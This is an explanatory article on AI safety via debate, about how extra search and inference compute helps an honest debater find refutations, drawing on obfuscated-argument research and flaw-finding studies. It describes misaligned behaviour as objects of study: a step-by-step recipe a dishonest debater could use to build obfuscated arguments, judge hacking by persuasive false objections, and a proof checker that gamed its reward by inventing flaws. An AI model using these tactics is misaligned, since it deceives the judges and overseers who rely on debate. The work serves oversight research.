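# Extra search and inference compute for the honest AI debater

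## When a refutation exists but the honest debater has not found it

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to answer or check unaided. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a weaker judge, either a person or a model that imitates one, and the judge's verdict determines their training rewards. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. Early work was mostly theory and debates between people, but laboratories have begun to train language models this way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers trained a single model on rewards from an AI judge. The rewards kept rising, but the model's true accuracy on mathematics peaked early and then fell. Training two models to argue against each other reduced this problem.

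Debate relies on someone pointing out what is wrong with a wrong answer. A flaw can be very hard to find even if it is easy to check once pointed out, and an honest debater that cannot find it may lose. The obvious remedy is to give the debater more computation, though how well this works depends on how the flaw is hidden.

### The game and the case for honesty

In the simplest version, both systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so neither side gains by letting the other's mistakes pass. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may have forgotten about passports,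 but competing to win leads the debaters to raise the issue.

The proposal depends on one claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, honesty is the best strategy, and systems trained to win should become more honest. Irving and colleagues treat whether the claim holds in any given setting as an empirical question, and they support the claim with a theorem and a small experiment.

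The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm instead of a human, which means the judge's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. Perfect play then settles every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. With only one debater, the same judge can settle only questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

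Counting primes shows how the second debater helps. Alice states how many primes there are among all numbers up to n bits long, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob picks out such a half. They repeat this on the half he picks, and after about n rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test one number for primality.

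Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. A judge network that saw six random pixels identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when two players who saw the whole image took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit that it had to name in advance. Both players chose their pixels by brute search, simulating 10,000 continuations per move and scoring each with the judge network. The liar got nine tries per image, one for each false digit, and won if any of them worked. Some of those wins were luck in the search. Averaging three runs for each false digit to reduce the luck raised the honest player's win rate from 87.7% to 88.9%, so the number of attempts each side had affected the score slightly even in this toy game.

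### Proposer, critic and honest side

Much of the later work uses an asymmetric version of the game, in which a proposer gives an answer and defends it while a critic attacks it. (Some papers call the proposer Alice or the prover, and the critic Bob or the estimator.) *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the game as code review. The proposer submits a large change to a program, and the critic claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The proposer traces the function through and defends it. The critic then picks out a single library call, and the proposer cites the library's documentation. The critic answers that the production system runs a different version of the library. A judge can check that last point in a minute without reading the rest of the code.

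The honest side is whichever debater is arguing for the truth on the question at hand. In a debate about whether some code works, that is the proposer if the code works and the critic if it has a bug. The label describes a position in one debate, not a model's character, because the same model often plays both roles and the honest role changes from question to question.

A refutation is a specific flaw or counterexample that shows a claim to be false and that the judge could check. An honest critic needs to find one for the proposer's answer, while an honest proposer needs to find them for the critic's false objections. In experiments, the organisers know the answers and can assign the honest role, but in training on open questions nobody knows which debater holds it, so nobody can simply give the honest side more compute.

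### What unlimited computation hides

In the prime-counting game, the judge never has to count primes, but Bob does, because in every round he must say which half Alice has miscounted. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes on the order of 2^(n/2) steps for n-bit numbers, or about 10^30 steps for 200-bit numbers. The theorem assumes Bob can do this computation, whereas Alice, if she is lying, can make up a total without counting.

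*Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues' account of debate research at OpenAI in 2019, describes what happens when Bob has to guess where the liar's errors are. Suppose both debaters can count small intervals exactly and can only estimate large ones, but know the true total for one large interval. The liar overstates that total and spreads the excess evenly over the two halves. Bob cannot tell which half is worse, so he picks one at random, and each pick puts half of the remaining errors out of his reach. If the number of rounds is well above the base-2 logarithm of the number of errors (four, for 16 errors), he will probably end at an interval where the liar's figure is correct.

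Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed the unrealistic assumption for some problems. The original framework needed an honest strategy that could simulate exponentially many steps of computation. Theirs needs only polynomially many, even against a liar that uses exponentially many. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post that extends this work, the honest side needs at most a logarithmic factor more computation than solving the problem takes. However, the proposer must write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge. For the code change, that would mean documenting how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. A model that reaches its answers by learned shortcuts may have no feasible way to produce such a document.

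### Three ways for a false claim to survive

A false claim can survive a debate because no short refutation of it exists. In an example from Irving and colleagues, a dishonest debater chooses the random noise in a simulation so that every step looks plausible but the final outcome is extremely improbable, which may leave no single step to object to. Claims that rest on long experience have a similar problem. Beth Barnes, who ran the OpenAI debate experiments, said in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan that a model may trust a rule of thumb because it worked across the training data, and neither debater can check that in a debate without going back through the data.

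A false claim can also survive a debate even though a refutation exists, because the honest debater has not found it. For example, a program may have a bug that a single input would expose, but the critic never tried that input.

Even if the honest debater finds the refutation, the judge may not accept it. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. Weak AI judges also have limits. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate improved on consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer unopposed, only when the judge was above a certain capability level.

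More search directly addresses the case where a refutation exists but the honest debater has not found it. It does nothing when no refutation exists. Its effect is mixed when the judge is unconvinced. A debater that has found five flaws can show the judge the plainest one, but the same search can also turn up arguments that win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses, which researchers call judge hacking.

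### Obfuscated arguments

Debaters had trouble finding flaws in debates between people. Barnes and colleagues asked people who understood physics to debate puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics* in front of judges who did not. In a typical puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

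Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak points. The team therefore changed the rules so that each round narrowed the debate to one disputed sub-claim, and a debater could question an earlier copy of the opponent. That copy had not seen the rest of the debate, so it could not reinterpret its earlier statements to suit later arguments. With human debaters, the team could only approximate these copies. The new rules helped against evasion and ambiguity.

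They did not help an honest debater who does not know where the mistake is. In one debate, Barnes played both sides of a puzzle about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side argued that one pipe squirts farther, citing Bernoulli's principle that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say which step was at fault.

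Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, named this the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false claim that both debaters know is flawed somewhere but in which neither can locate the flaw. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they had been studying. Their recipe goes roughly as follows:

1. Take the answer you have to defend, true or not.
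2. Pick a related sub-claim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should be substantial enough to support your answer if the judge grants it.
3. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it implies your answer.
4. Defend each of those points in the same way, and keep going.

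After enough repetitions the debater is either defending something true or has collected a stock of substantial false claims to build on.

A version in formal logic shows why the critic struggles to find the false assertion. Let F be the false claim and let A be a statement with an even chance of being true. The proposer asserts "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is false, it is the first, and if A is true, it is the second. To defend "A", the proposer takes another even-odds statement B and asserts "B implies A" and "(B implies A) implies A". It splits "A implies F" in the same way with a statement C. Exactly one of the resulting four assertions is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After k rounds of splitting there are 2^k assertions. A critic that can only guess therefore has a hit rate, the probability that one independent attempt finds a valid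 refutation, of 1 in 2^k, or 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds. This is easy for the proposer, which needs only a supply of statements about which neither side is sure.

Under the OpenAI rules of 2019, an argument stood if the opponent could not exhibit a flaw in it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) says that a dishonest debater can force a draw under debate protocols of this kind. Reversing the rule, so that a long argument fails whenever the critic claims it has a flaw somewhere, would let a dishonest critic defeat honest arguments, which can also be long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano drew partial argument trees for the right answers to two of their puzzles. With less than half of each tree expanded, there were already around 30 nodes. The largest disagreement they found at the ends of the branches was between a claim of about 100% and one of 96%, and a judge would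 often have needed at least 99% confidence to side with the honest debater. Honest and dishonest arguments look much the same to the judge, because every step that anyone checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

Expertise helps the honest debater less than one would expect. An expert often knows the answer for reasons unrelated to the structure of the opponent's argument, such as the impossibility of perpetual motion, and these reasons don't show which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can verify only arguments in which a random search would find a flaw if there were one, either because the argument is small or because it takes many errors to overturn it. Limiting debaters to polynomial time reduces the class of problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, roughly the problems with a proof short enough to write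 out in full and check using some randomness.

How often this would happen with AI debaters is less clear. Barnes told Filan that her team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that people can produce such arguments at will, but they had built and examined a number of them and become pessimistic. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in its human debates. Those debaters could quote evidence to the judge, which probably makes a false claim easier to identify than in a physics puzzle, and the researchers left open whether obfuscated arguments would be a problem on harder questions. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind still listed the problem as open, describing an opponent who "can do no better than random guessing".

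### A number with hidden factors

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this most clearly with RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. When they wrote, no one was close to being able to factor it. The debaters argue over whether it has any factors besides 1 and itself.

The honest debater says that the number is composite. It runs a primality test, a fast algorithm that determines whether a number is prime, and offers a proof that the test is sound. The test shows that factors exist but does not identify them. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime and supports this with two claims, that it has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X. It picks X so that both claims look equally doubtful.

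At least one of the two claims is false, and the honest debater could refute it with a single number, a factor of RSA-2048, which the judge could check with one division. But the honest debater cannot produce that number or say which claim to attack. If it could reliably tell which side of any X a factor lies on, it could factor RSA-2048 by repeated halving, reaching the smaller factor in about a thousand steps. The dishonest debater can also make a guess as unlikely to succeed as it likes by cutting the range into more intervals, because at most two of them contain a factor, however many there are.

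The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint as the honest one, claiming that the soundness proof contains an error it cannot find. Barnes and Christiano do not think this would defeat debate in the RSA case. The honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof would be far easier to find than the factors of a huge number, so failing to find one is evidence that the proof is sound. They worry about subjects where nobody can show the judge that one error would be easier to find than the other. Barnes said that in mechanics an argument might strike her as fishy, while in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable one looks like.

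RSA-2048 is also an extreme case because a critic that has searched a billionth of the range for a factor has nothing to show the judge. In the discussion under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one participant pointed out that a weaker form of obfuscation is common, in which a proposer offers the best answer it has found so far, knowing that further work might uncover a better one. In most such cases, a critic with more resources can do that work and win. With factoring, however, there is "an extremely wide gap between nothing and finding a prime factor".

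### What one could give the honest side

One response is to change the rules so that the critic no longer has to locate the flaw. In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the critic assigns a probability to each sub-claim and the proposer has to show where those probabilities are wrong, so the critic wins if neither side can find the error. The drawback is that the proposer can no longer win with some correct arguments, those whose conclusions depend on small changes in the probabilities. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) also proves that better rules cannot remove the need for search altogether in protocols that can only put questions to human judgement and observe the answers.

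The other response is more inference compute, meaning computation spent while a model is answering, as opposed to while its weights are being trained. It can take several forms:

- More samples. The critic attacks the same answer many times over, and one good attempt is enough. This helps most when the hit rate is low but not negligible.
- Longer reasoning. A single attempt works through more of the opponent's argument before it commits to an objection.
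- Tools. The debater runs the code, searches for a counterexample by machine or looks up documents. Barnes and Christiano thought their honest debater would probably lose one branch of an iceberg argument for want of this sort of preparation, since nobody had thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotes were available.
- Calls to a model of the judge. Irving and colleagues expected trained models to stand in for people in most debates, because human time is expensive. A debater that can query such a model can try out its refutations before it presents one, much as the players in the digit experiment scored every simulated continuation with the judge network.

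## More attempts and longer reasoning: how the chance of finding a flaw grows

The simplest way to give an honest critic more compute is to run it again on the same claim. Suppose the claim is false and each attempt finds a valid refutation with probability p, the hit rate. If k attempts are independent, they all miss with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

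If each independent attempt finds the flaw with probability p, the critic misses it in all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. Setting this equal to δ, the largest acceptable chance of missing the flaw, gives k = ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − p). When p is small, −ln(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so k is about ln(1/δ)/p. For a 95% chance of success, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the critic needs about 3/p attempts.

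| Hit rate p | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance | Attempts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising the chance of finding a flaw from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more attempts, but a flaw that is ten times harder to hit takes ten times as many. In an obfuscated argument, each further round of splitting doubles the number of attempts needed, so a 95% chance takes about 3,070 attempts after ten rounds and about 3.1 million after twenty. These figures hold only if the critic can recognise the false assertion when it lands on it.

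Security research gives some idea of how often a model finds a real flaw. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) searched the Linux kernel's file-sharing code with OpenAI's o3 model, without tools or an agent framework, and used known bugs as a benchmark. According to Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel*, o3 found one known authentication flaw in 8 of 100 runs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3 of 100. At those rates, a 95% chance of finding the flaw takes 36 runs of o3 or 99 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

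The formula also shows the limits of what a judge can conclude from a failed search. If 300 attempts all miss, a hit rate above 1% becomes implausible. But 300 attempts would still miss a flaw with a hit rate of 0.1% about 74% of the time.

### Why the average hit rate misleads

The formula applies to one claim at a time, and some flaws are far easier to find than others. Suppose half of all false claims have a hit rate of 10% and the other half have a hit rate of 0.001%. With 100 attempts, the critic refutes about 50% of false claims, because it refutes practically all of the easy half and only one in a thousand of the hard half. Applying the formula to the average hit rate of 5% would give 99% instead. Increasing the number of attempts to 1,000 raises the total only to 50.5%, and reaching 95% would take about 230,000 attempts.

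When hit rates differ across claims, using the average rate to predict the chance of finding a flaw over several attempts gives too high an estimate. Each further attempt at a claim adds less than the one before, so a high hit rate on some claims cannot make up for a low one on others. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) makes this point about repeated security assessments, and it holds even when the attempts at each task are fully independent.

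The error can be large in practice. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 independent attempts at mathematics and programming problems and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. Refuting a claim is a different task, but the arithmetic is the same if someone can check the result.

Coverage kept growing over the whole range. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from open-source software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time resolved 43%. On programming-contest problems, the small model Gemma-2B's coverage rose more than 300-fold, from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. It would have reached about 86% if each attempt had had a 0.02% chance of solving every problem. Pythia models solved none of the contest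 problems in 10,000 attempts.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, made the comparison explicitly with data from the same study. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, in 27% of attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The measured success rates for individual problems give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

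These figures measure whether any of the attempts is right, and someone still has to pick out the right one. On MATH, Brown and colleagues raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44% by going from 100 to 10,000 attempts, but their best automatic method of choosing an answer improved only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) showed in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* that extra attempts can make the final choice worse when the selector is imperfect.

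### How the hardest flaws shape the curve

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained why coverage grows so slowly in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. They confirmed this for Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. But the failure rate averaged over all the problems falls only as a power of the number of attempts.

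Problems with very low hit rates slow the fall in the average failure rate. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of problems with hit rate p behaves like p^(b−1) as p approaches zero, the average failure rate after k attempts falls like k^(−b). The converse also holds under mild conditions. If hit rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, then b = 1 and the average failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1), so getting it down to 1% takes 99 attempts. Seven would be enough if every problem had the average hit rate of 50%.

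*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that under such a power law, each halving of the failure rate takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts. That is four times as many if b is 1/2, and sixteen times as many if b is 1/4. If the model cannot solve some share of the problems, coverage cannot exceed the remaining share, however large the budget.

Anyone planning a search budget for a critic therefore needs to know how hit rates are distributed across claims, which they could measure on claims with known flaws. In tests on synthetic data, Schaeffer and colleagues predicted the exponent b by fitting the distribution of single-attempt success rates, with roughly a tenth of the error they got from fitting the coverage curve. But 1,000 attempts per claim cannot distinguish a hit rate of one in 10,000 from one in a billion, so forecasts for much larger budgets depend on a guess about the shape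 of the distribution at such low rates.

Repeated searches for software bugs often level off early. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), an AI agent tried to reproduce 100 known bugs in the Linux kernel. It had reproduced 56 after one run, 63 after two and 64 after three, and further runs added none. The first two runs had an average success rate of 54%. If every bug had had a 54% chance of being reproduced in each run, two runs would have reproduced about 79 bugs and three about 90.

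*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a benchmark from a security vendor, shows a similar split between flaws a model nearly always finds and flaws it nearly always misses. Of the 158 reference flaws that models found at least once, 134 appeared in all five identical scans, so repeated scanning can only help with the rest. Reports that matched no reference flaw were much less stable, with about 14% appearing in all five scans and half in just one. Some of these may be real flaws missing from the vendor's list, but a critic that scans repeatedly will collect many such reports, and someone has to sort them.

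Extra runs helped more in *The History Is the Detector* (2026), which scanned the image-processing library Pillow ten times with GPT-5-mini. Three runs found 75.8% of what all ten found, and five found 85.7%. The second run added 32 findings on average, and the third added 18. But the scan could only find flaws that its detection rules covered, however many times it ran.

### Blind spots that copies share

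A hit rate near zero often reflects a blind spot shared by every copy of the model, because another run with fresh randomness draws on the same knowledge and tends to search the same places. Attempts at a particular claim may be statistically independent, but outcomes are correlated across claims because some claims are harder than others. If 50 attempts at a claim have failed, it is probably one of the hard ones, and the next attempt will probably fail too.

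Even a weak correlation between attempts can greatly reduce the chance that at least one finds a flaw. In the example with hit rates of 10% and 0.001%, the outcomes of two attempts at a randomly chosen false claim have a correlation of only about 0.05, but this cuts the success rate of 100 attempts from 99% to 50%.

When the debaters are copies of one model, the gap in knowledge that led the proposer into a mistake may also keep the critic from noticing it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) lists debate among the oversight methods that depend on models checking other models. If two models make the same mistake, nothing flags it because they agree.

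AI judges often make the same errors. In Iyengar's data, a third of 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems convinced at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of a single call raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, but on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it cut that share by a quarter. Voting reinforces whichever verdict most calls would give. An honest critic has an advantage because it does not need most of its attempts to agree. If only one of 64 attempts finds a valid refutation, the critic can present that one.

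Different prompts can find flaws that repeating the same prompt misses. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well AI models detect errors in chains of reasoning. With a generic prompt, they caught 31% of missing premises. A prompt built around a taxonomy of errors raised this to 79%, while the rate of false alarms on sound reasoning stayed at 20%. A prompt aimed at missing premises reached 90% but produced false alarms on half of the sound chains. The prompt made little difference for contradictions and invented facts, so varied prompts seem to help mainly with errors that a model does not look for unless told to.

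A different model helps to the extent that it succeeds where the first one fails. If a second model had a 10% hit rate on exactly those claims where the first has 0.001%, splitting 100 attempts evenly between the two models would refute 99.5% of false claims instead of 50%.

Real models are much more alike than that. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a base architecture. In Iyengar's data, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems had a correlation of 0.80. Mixing the two models added 1.6 percentage points, but would have added 5 if their failures had been independent. On SWE-bench Verified, a related set of software tasks, 26 of the 500 issues were not resolved by any of the 175 submitted systems.

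Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested the idea on flaw-finding, with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another developer's model caught 56.7%. This evidence is weak because the records of the same-model reviews are incomplete. The mixed pair also did not significantly beat two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the benefit may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing models.

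### Many short attempts or one long one

The critic can also use its compute budget for fewer, longer attempts. When hit rates are low, doubling the length is worthwhile if it more than doubles the hit rate. For example, 100 attempts with a hit rate of 1% have a 63% chance of finding a flaw. The same budget allows 50 attempts of twice the length. With these, the chance rises to 78% if the hit rate is 3%, but falls to 53% if it is only 1.5%.

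Longer reasoning matters most for flaws that appear only after a chain of dependent steps. To show that a program returns a wrong value, a critic may have to trace the value through ten function calls, each of which needs the result of the one before. An attempt that reaches its length limit after five calls will not find the error, even if a thousand such attempts run in parallel. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that problems of this kind occur in mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequential decision-making, and that parallel computation cannot solve them efficiently. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that, on some graph reasoning tasks, one long chain of reasoning can match exponentially many short ones.

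*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested whether many short answers could replace step-by-step reasoning in long tasks that require accurate execution. For the Gemma3 models it tested, a majority vote among short answers helped only marginally and did much worse than reasoning that used the same number of tokens (the small units of text that language models process).

Parallel attempts suit flaws that could be in many places but are quick to recognise once the critic looks in the right place, such as a single unjustified lemma in a long proof or an input that crashes a function. They also protect against a bad start. A critic that misreads a definition at the beginning may carry the mistake through a long attempt, but a fresh attempt may read it correctly.

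However, independent attempts waste effort by checking some places more than once. A critic that picks at random among 1,024 equally likely places needs about 3,070 picks for a 95% chance of hitting the flawed one. If it remembers where it has looked and skips those places, it needs 973. Parallel copies can also avoid repeats if someone divides the places among them in advance.

Experiments on mathematics problems conflict on whether longer reasoning or parallel attempts work better. *L1* (2025), which trained a model to control the length of its reasoning, found that longer reasoning almost always beat majority voting with the same number of tokens. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that parallel attempts did better for three other models on AIME 2025, a high-school competition. The results may differ partly because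 the later study had each model answer several times in a row with earlier output in view, instead of reasoning for longer.

Neither comparison applies directly to debate. Both combined parallel attempts by majority vote, which discards a correct answer that appears only once, but an honest critic may need only one rare refutation. *LSR-Ben* (2026) compared how well models spot wrong reasoning steps with and without extended thinking. Extended thinking generally helped, except in analogical reasoning, where the paper attributes the poorer results to overthinking.

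### Repeated checks of mathematical proofs

Mathematical proofs are a good test of repeated criticism because one serious error invalidates a proof, and experts can usually agree on whether the error is there. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to list the flaws in a proof and score the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, this checker could get full reward by giving a bad proof the right low score while inventing the flaw. The team therefore trained a second checker to judge whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score.

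They then used repetition to label new proofs without human graders. They ran n independent checks on each proof, then m second-level checks on each analysis that reported a flaw. An analysis counted if most of its second-level checks confirmed it. If none of the n checks found a confirmed flaw, the proof received full marks. The approach relies on the observations that more checks are more likely to catch a real flaw and that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one.

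For the hardest problems, the team generated more proofs and checked each one more times. The search started with 64 candidate proofs and 64 checks of each, or 4,096 checks in total. In each round, the 64 best proofs were each paired with eight checks, preferably ones that had found flaws. The model then wrote a revised proof from each pair. The search stopped after 16 rounds or when a proof passed all 64 checks. The model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90, and solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

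Passing 64 checks is good evidence against flaws that the checker can detect. If the checks are independent, a flaw that each check has a 5% chance of catching would survive all 64 about 4% of the time, and a flaw with a 1% chance of being caught would survive 53% of the time. The search makes it more likely that a flawed proof passes every check, because it produces many proofs and stops at one in which the checker finds nothing. This does not seem to have been a serious problem in these competitions. The proofs that experts judged complete had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified the real flaws in its own work.

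More checks also mean more false alarms. If each check wrongly objects to a sound proof 2% of the time, there is a 73% chance that at least one of 64 independent checks will object to it. A critic that presented every objection would soon exhaust the judge, so these systems check the objections too.

Repeated checking finds a smaller share of errors in research mathematics than in competition proofs. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) ran up to eight checks per proof and kept every error that any check reported. This found about 90% of the wrong steps in competition proofs, but only roughly 60% of the known errors in 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake.

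They also tried 16 proofs from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' own research. A single ordinary check by GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors that expert referees had reported, and repeating it added almost nothing. When the model first rewrote each proof as self-contained blocks with explicit premises and conclusions, then checked each block separately, it found 66% of the errors in one run and 71% over repeated runs. The set had only 24 errors, so the last improvement amounts to about one error, but reorganising the proofs still helped more than repeating the ordinary check.

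Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, reached a similar result while allowing the checker to reject at most 5% of valid proofs. Under this limit, gpt-oss-120b rejected 38.4% of invalid solutions to Putnam problems when asked for 16 verdicts on each whole proof. Further verdicts soon stopped helping, because they only give a more precise estimate of how often the model objects.

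In the alternative method, the model looked for specific errors in the whole proof, then in each half and each quarter, and examined every proposed error 16 times. This raised the rejection rate to 70.4%. Some of the increase could be due to extra compute, but on research-level proofs the method also did better at every token budget the team compared. With stronger models, it found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years.

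Searching at several scales need not take much more compute. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) checks the whole proof first, then smaller and smaller parts, and drops a proof as soon as a check detects an error, so only proofs that keep passing use the full compute budget.

### Larger budgets for code review

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) studied how much inference compute OpenAI's automated code reviewer needs. It measured how many bugs GPT-5.1-Codex recovered at different budgets, using bugs that an earlier reviewing model had reported and people had confirmed. The model caught a large share of the serious bugs with a small fraction of the tokens spent on writing the code. Larger budgets mostly reduced false alarms.

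This is encouraging for an honest critic because it suggests that finding a bug can take far less compute than writing the code. But the reviewer did consistently better on code written by people than on code written by Codex, which is the same underlying model in a different role. Its performance on Codex's code also dropped faster as the budget shrank. Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, although Codex's bugs may just be harder to find.

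In everyday use the difference is smaller. Programmers revised their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by people. OpenAI had tuned the deployed reviewer to raise fewer false alarms, even though it would miss some bugs as a result, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time.

The budget experiment tested only bugs that an earlier model had already found. This is an important limitation for debate, because the test set would leave out flaws that this whole family of models tends to overlook. The results therefore cannot show whether a larger budget would uncover such flaws.

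## Choosing which candidate refutation to show the judge

A critic that makes more attempts collects more objections, and most of them may be false. Suppose an answer is wrong, and each attempt has a 1% chance of finding the flaw and otherwise produces a false objection. After 100 attempts, the critic will have on average one valid refutation and 99 false objections. If the answer is right, all 100 objections are false. A critic that picks at random when the answer is wrong will choose a valid refutation 1% of the time, no better than with a single attempt, so the extra attempts help only if the critic can tell which objection to use.

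### Three selection rules

The critic could check each objection and keep only those that pass, for example by running a program on the input that supposedly breaks it. Because false objections can far outnumber valid ones, the check must rarely pass a false one. In the example above, a check that passes every valid refutation and 5% of the false objections leaves one valid refutation among about five false ones. For most of the remaining objections to be valid, the check would have to pass fewer than 1% of the false ones. Running a program can be that reliable, but many objections can't be tested this way, such as a complaint that an experiment's design hides a confounding factor.

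The critic can instead choose by its own confidence, which takes less compute. It presents the objection it rates most likely to be right, or accepts the answer if it believes none of them. This fails when the critic is confidently wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives two examples. In one, a critic traced a correct program by hand, left out the line that updates a counter, and concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the omission, the critic repeated the same trace. In the other, a critic worked out the right rule for a grid puzzle but misread a 6 in the proposer's answer as a 7. It kept objecting to the 7 even after the proposer quoted the row.

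The critic can also present whichever objection most lowers a judge model's belief in the answer. This rewards persuasion as well as truth, because a false objection that fools the judge scores as high as a valid refutation.

That risk grows with the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt on a wrong answer has a 10% chance of producing a refutation that convinces the judge, and each attempt on a right answer has a 5% chance of producing a false objection that does. With one attempt, the judge rejects 10% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If the critic presents the most damaging of ten objections, those rates rise to 65% and 40%. With 50 objections they are over 99% and 92%, so the verdict is weak evidence of whether the answer is right. If the critic first ran a check that removed nine in ten of the false objections, the judge would reject 22% of right answers with 50 attempts. Combining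 the rules therefore makes sense where possible, with the critic discarding objections that fail a check and then using the judge model to choose the clearest of the rest.

AI judges are easy enough to mislead that choosing refutations by their effect on the judge is risky. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges that handle both images and text. Given a plausible explanation, judges accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one. An explanation with no real content had this effect only 10% of the time. Explanations written to persuade worked no better than plain ones, so a critic that selects this way could end up with misleading objections even if none was written to mislead. The study tested arguments in favour of answers, and attacks on answers may work differently. Two of the strongest judges, Gemini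 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

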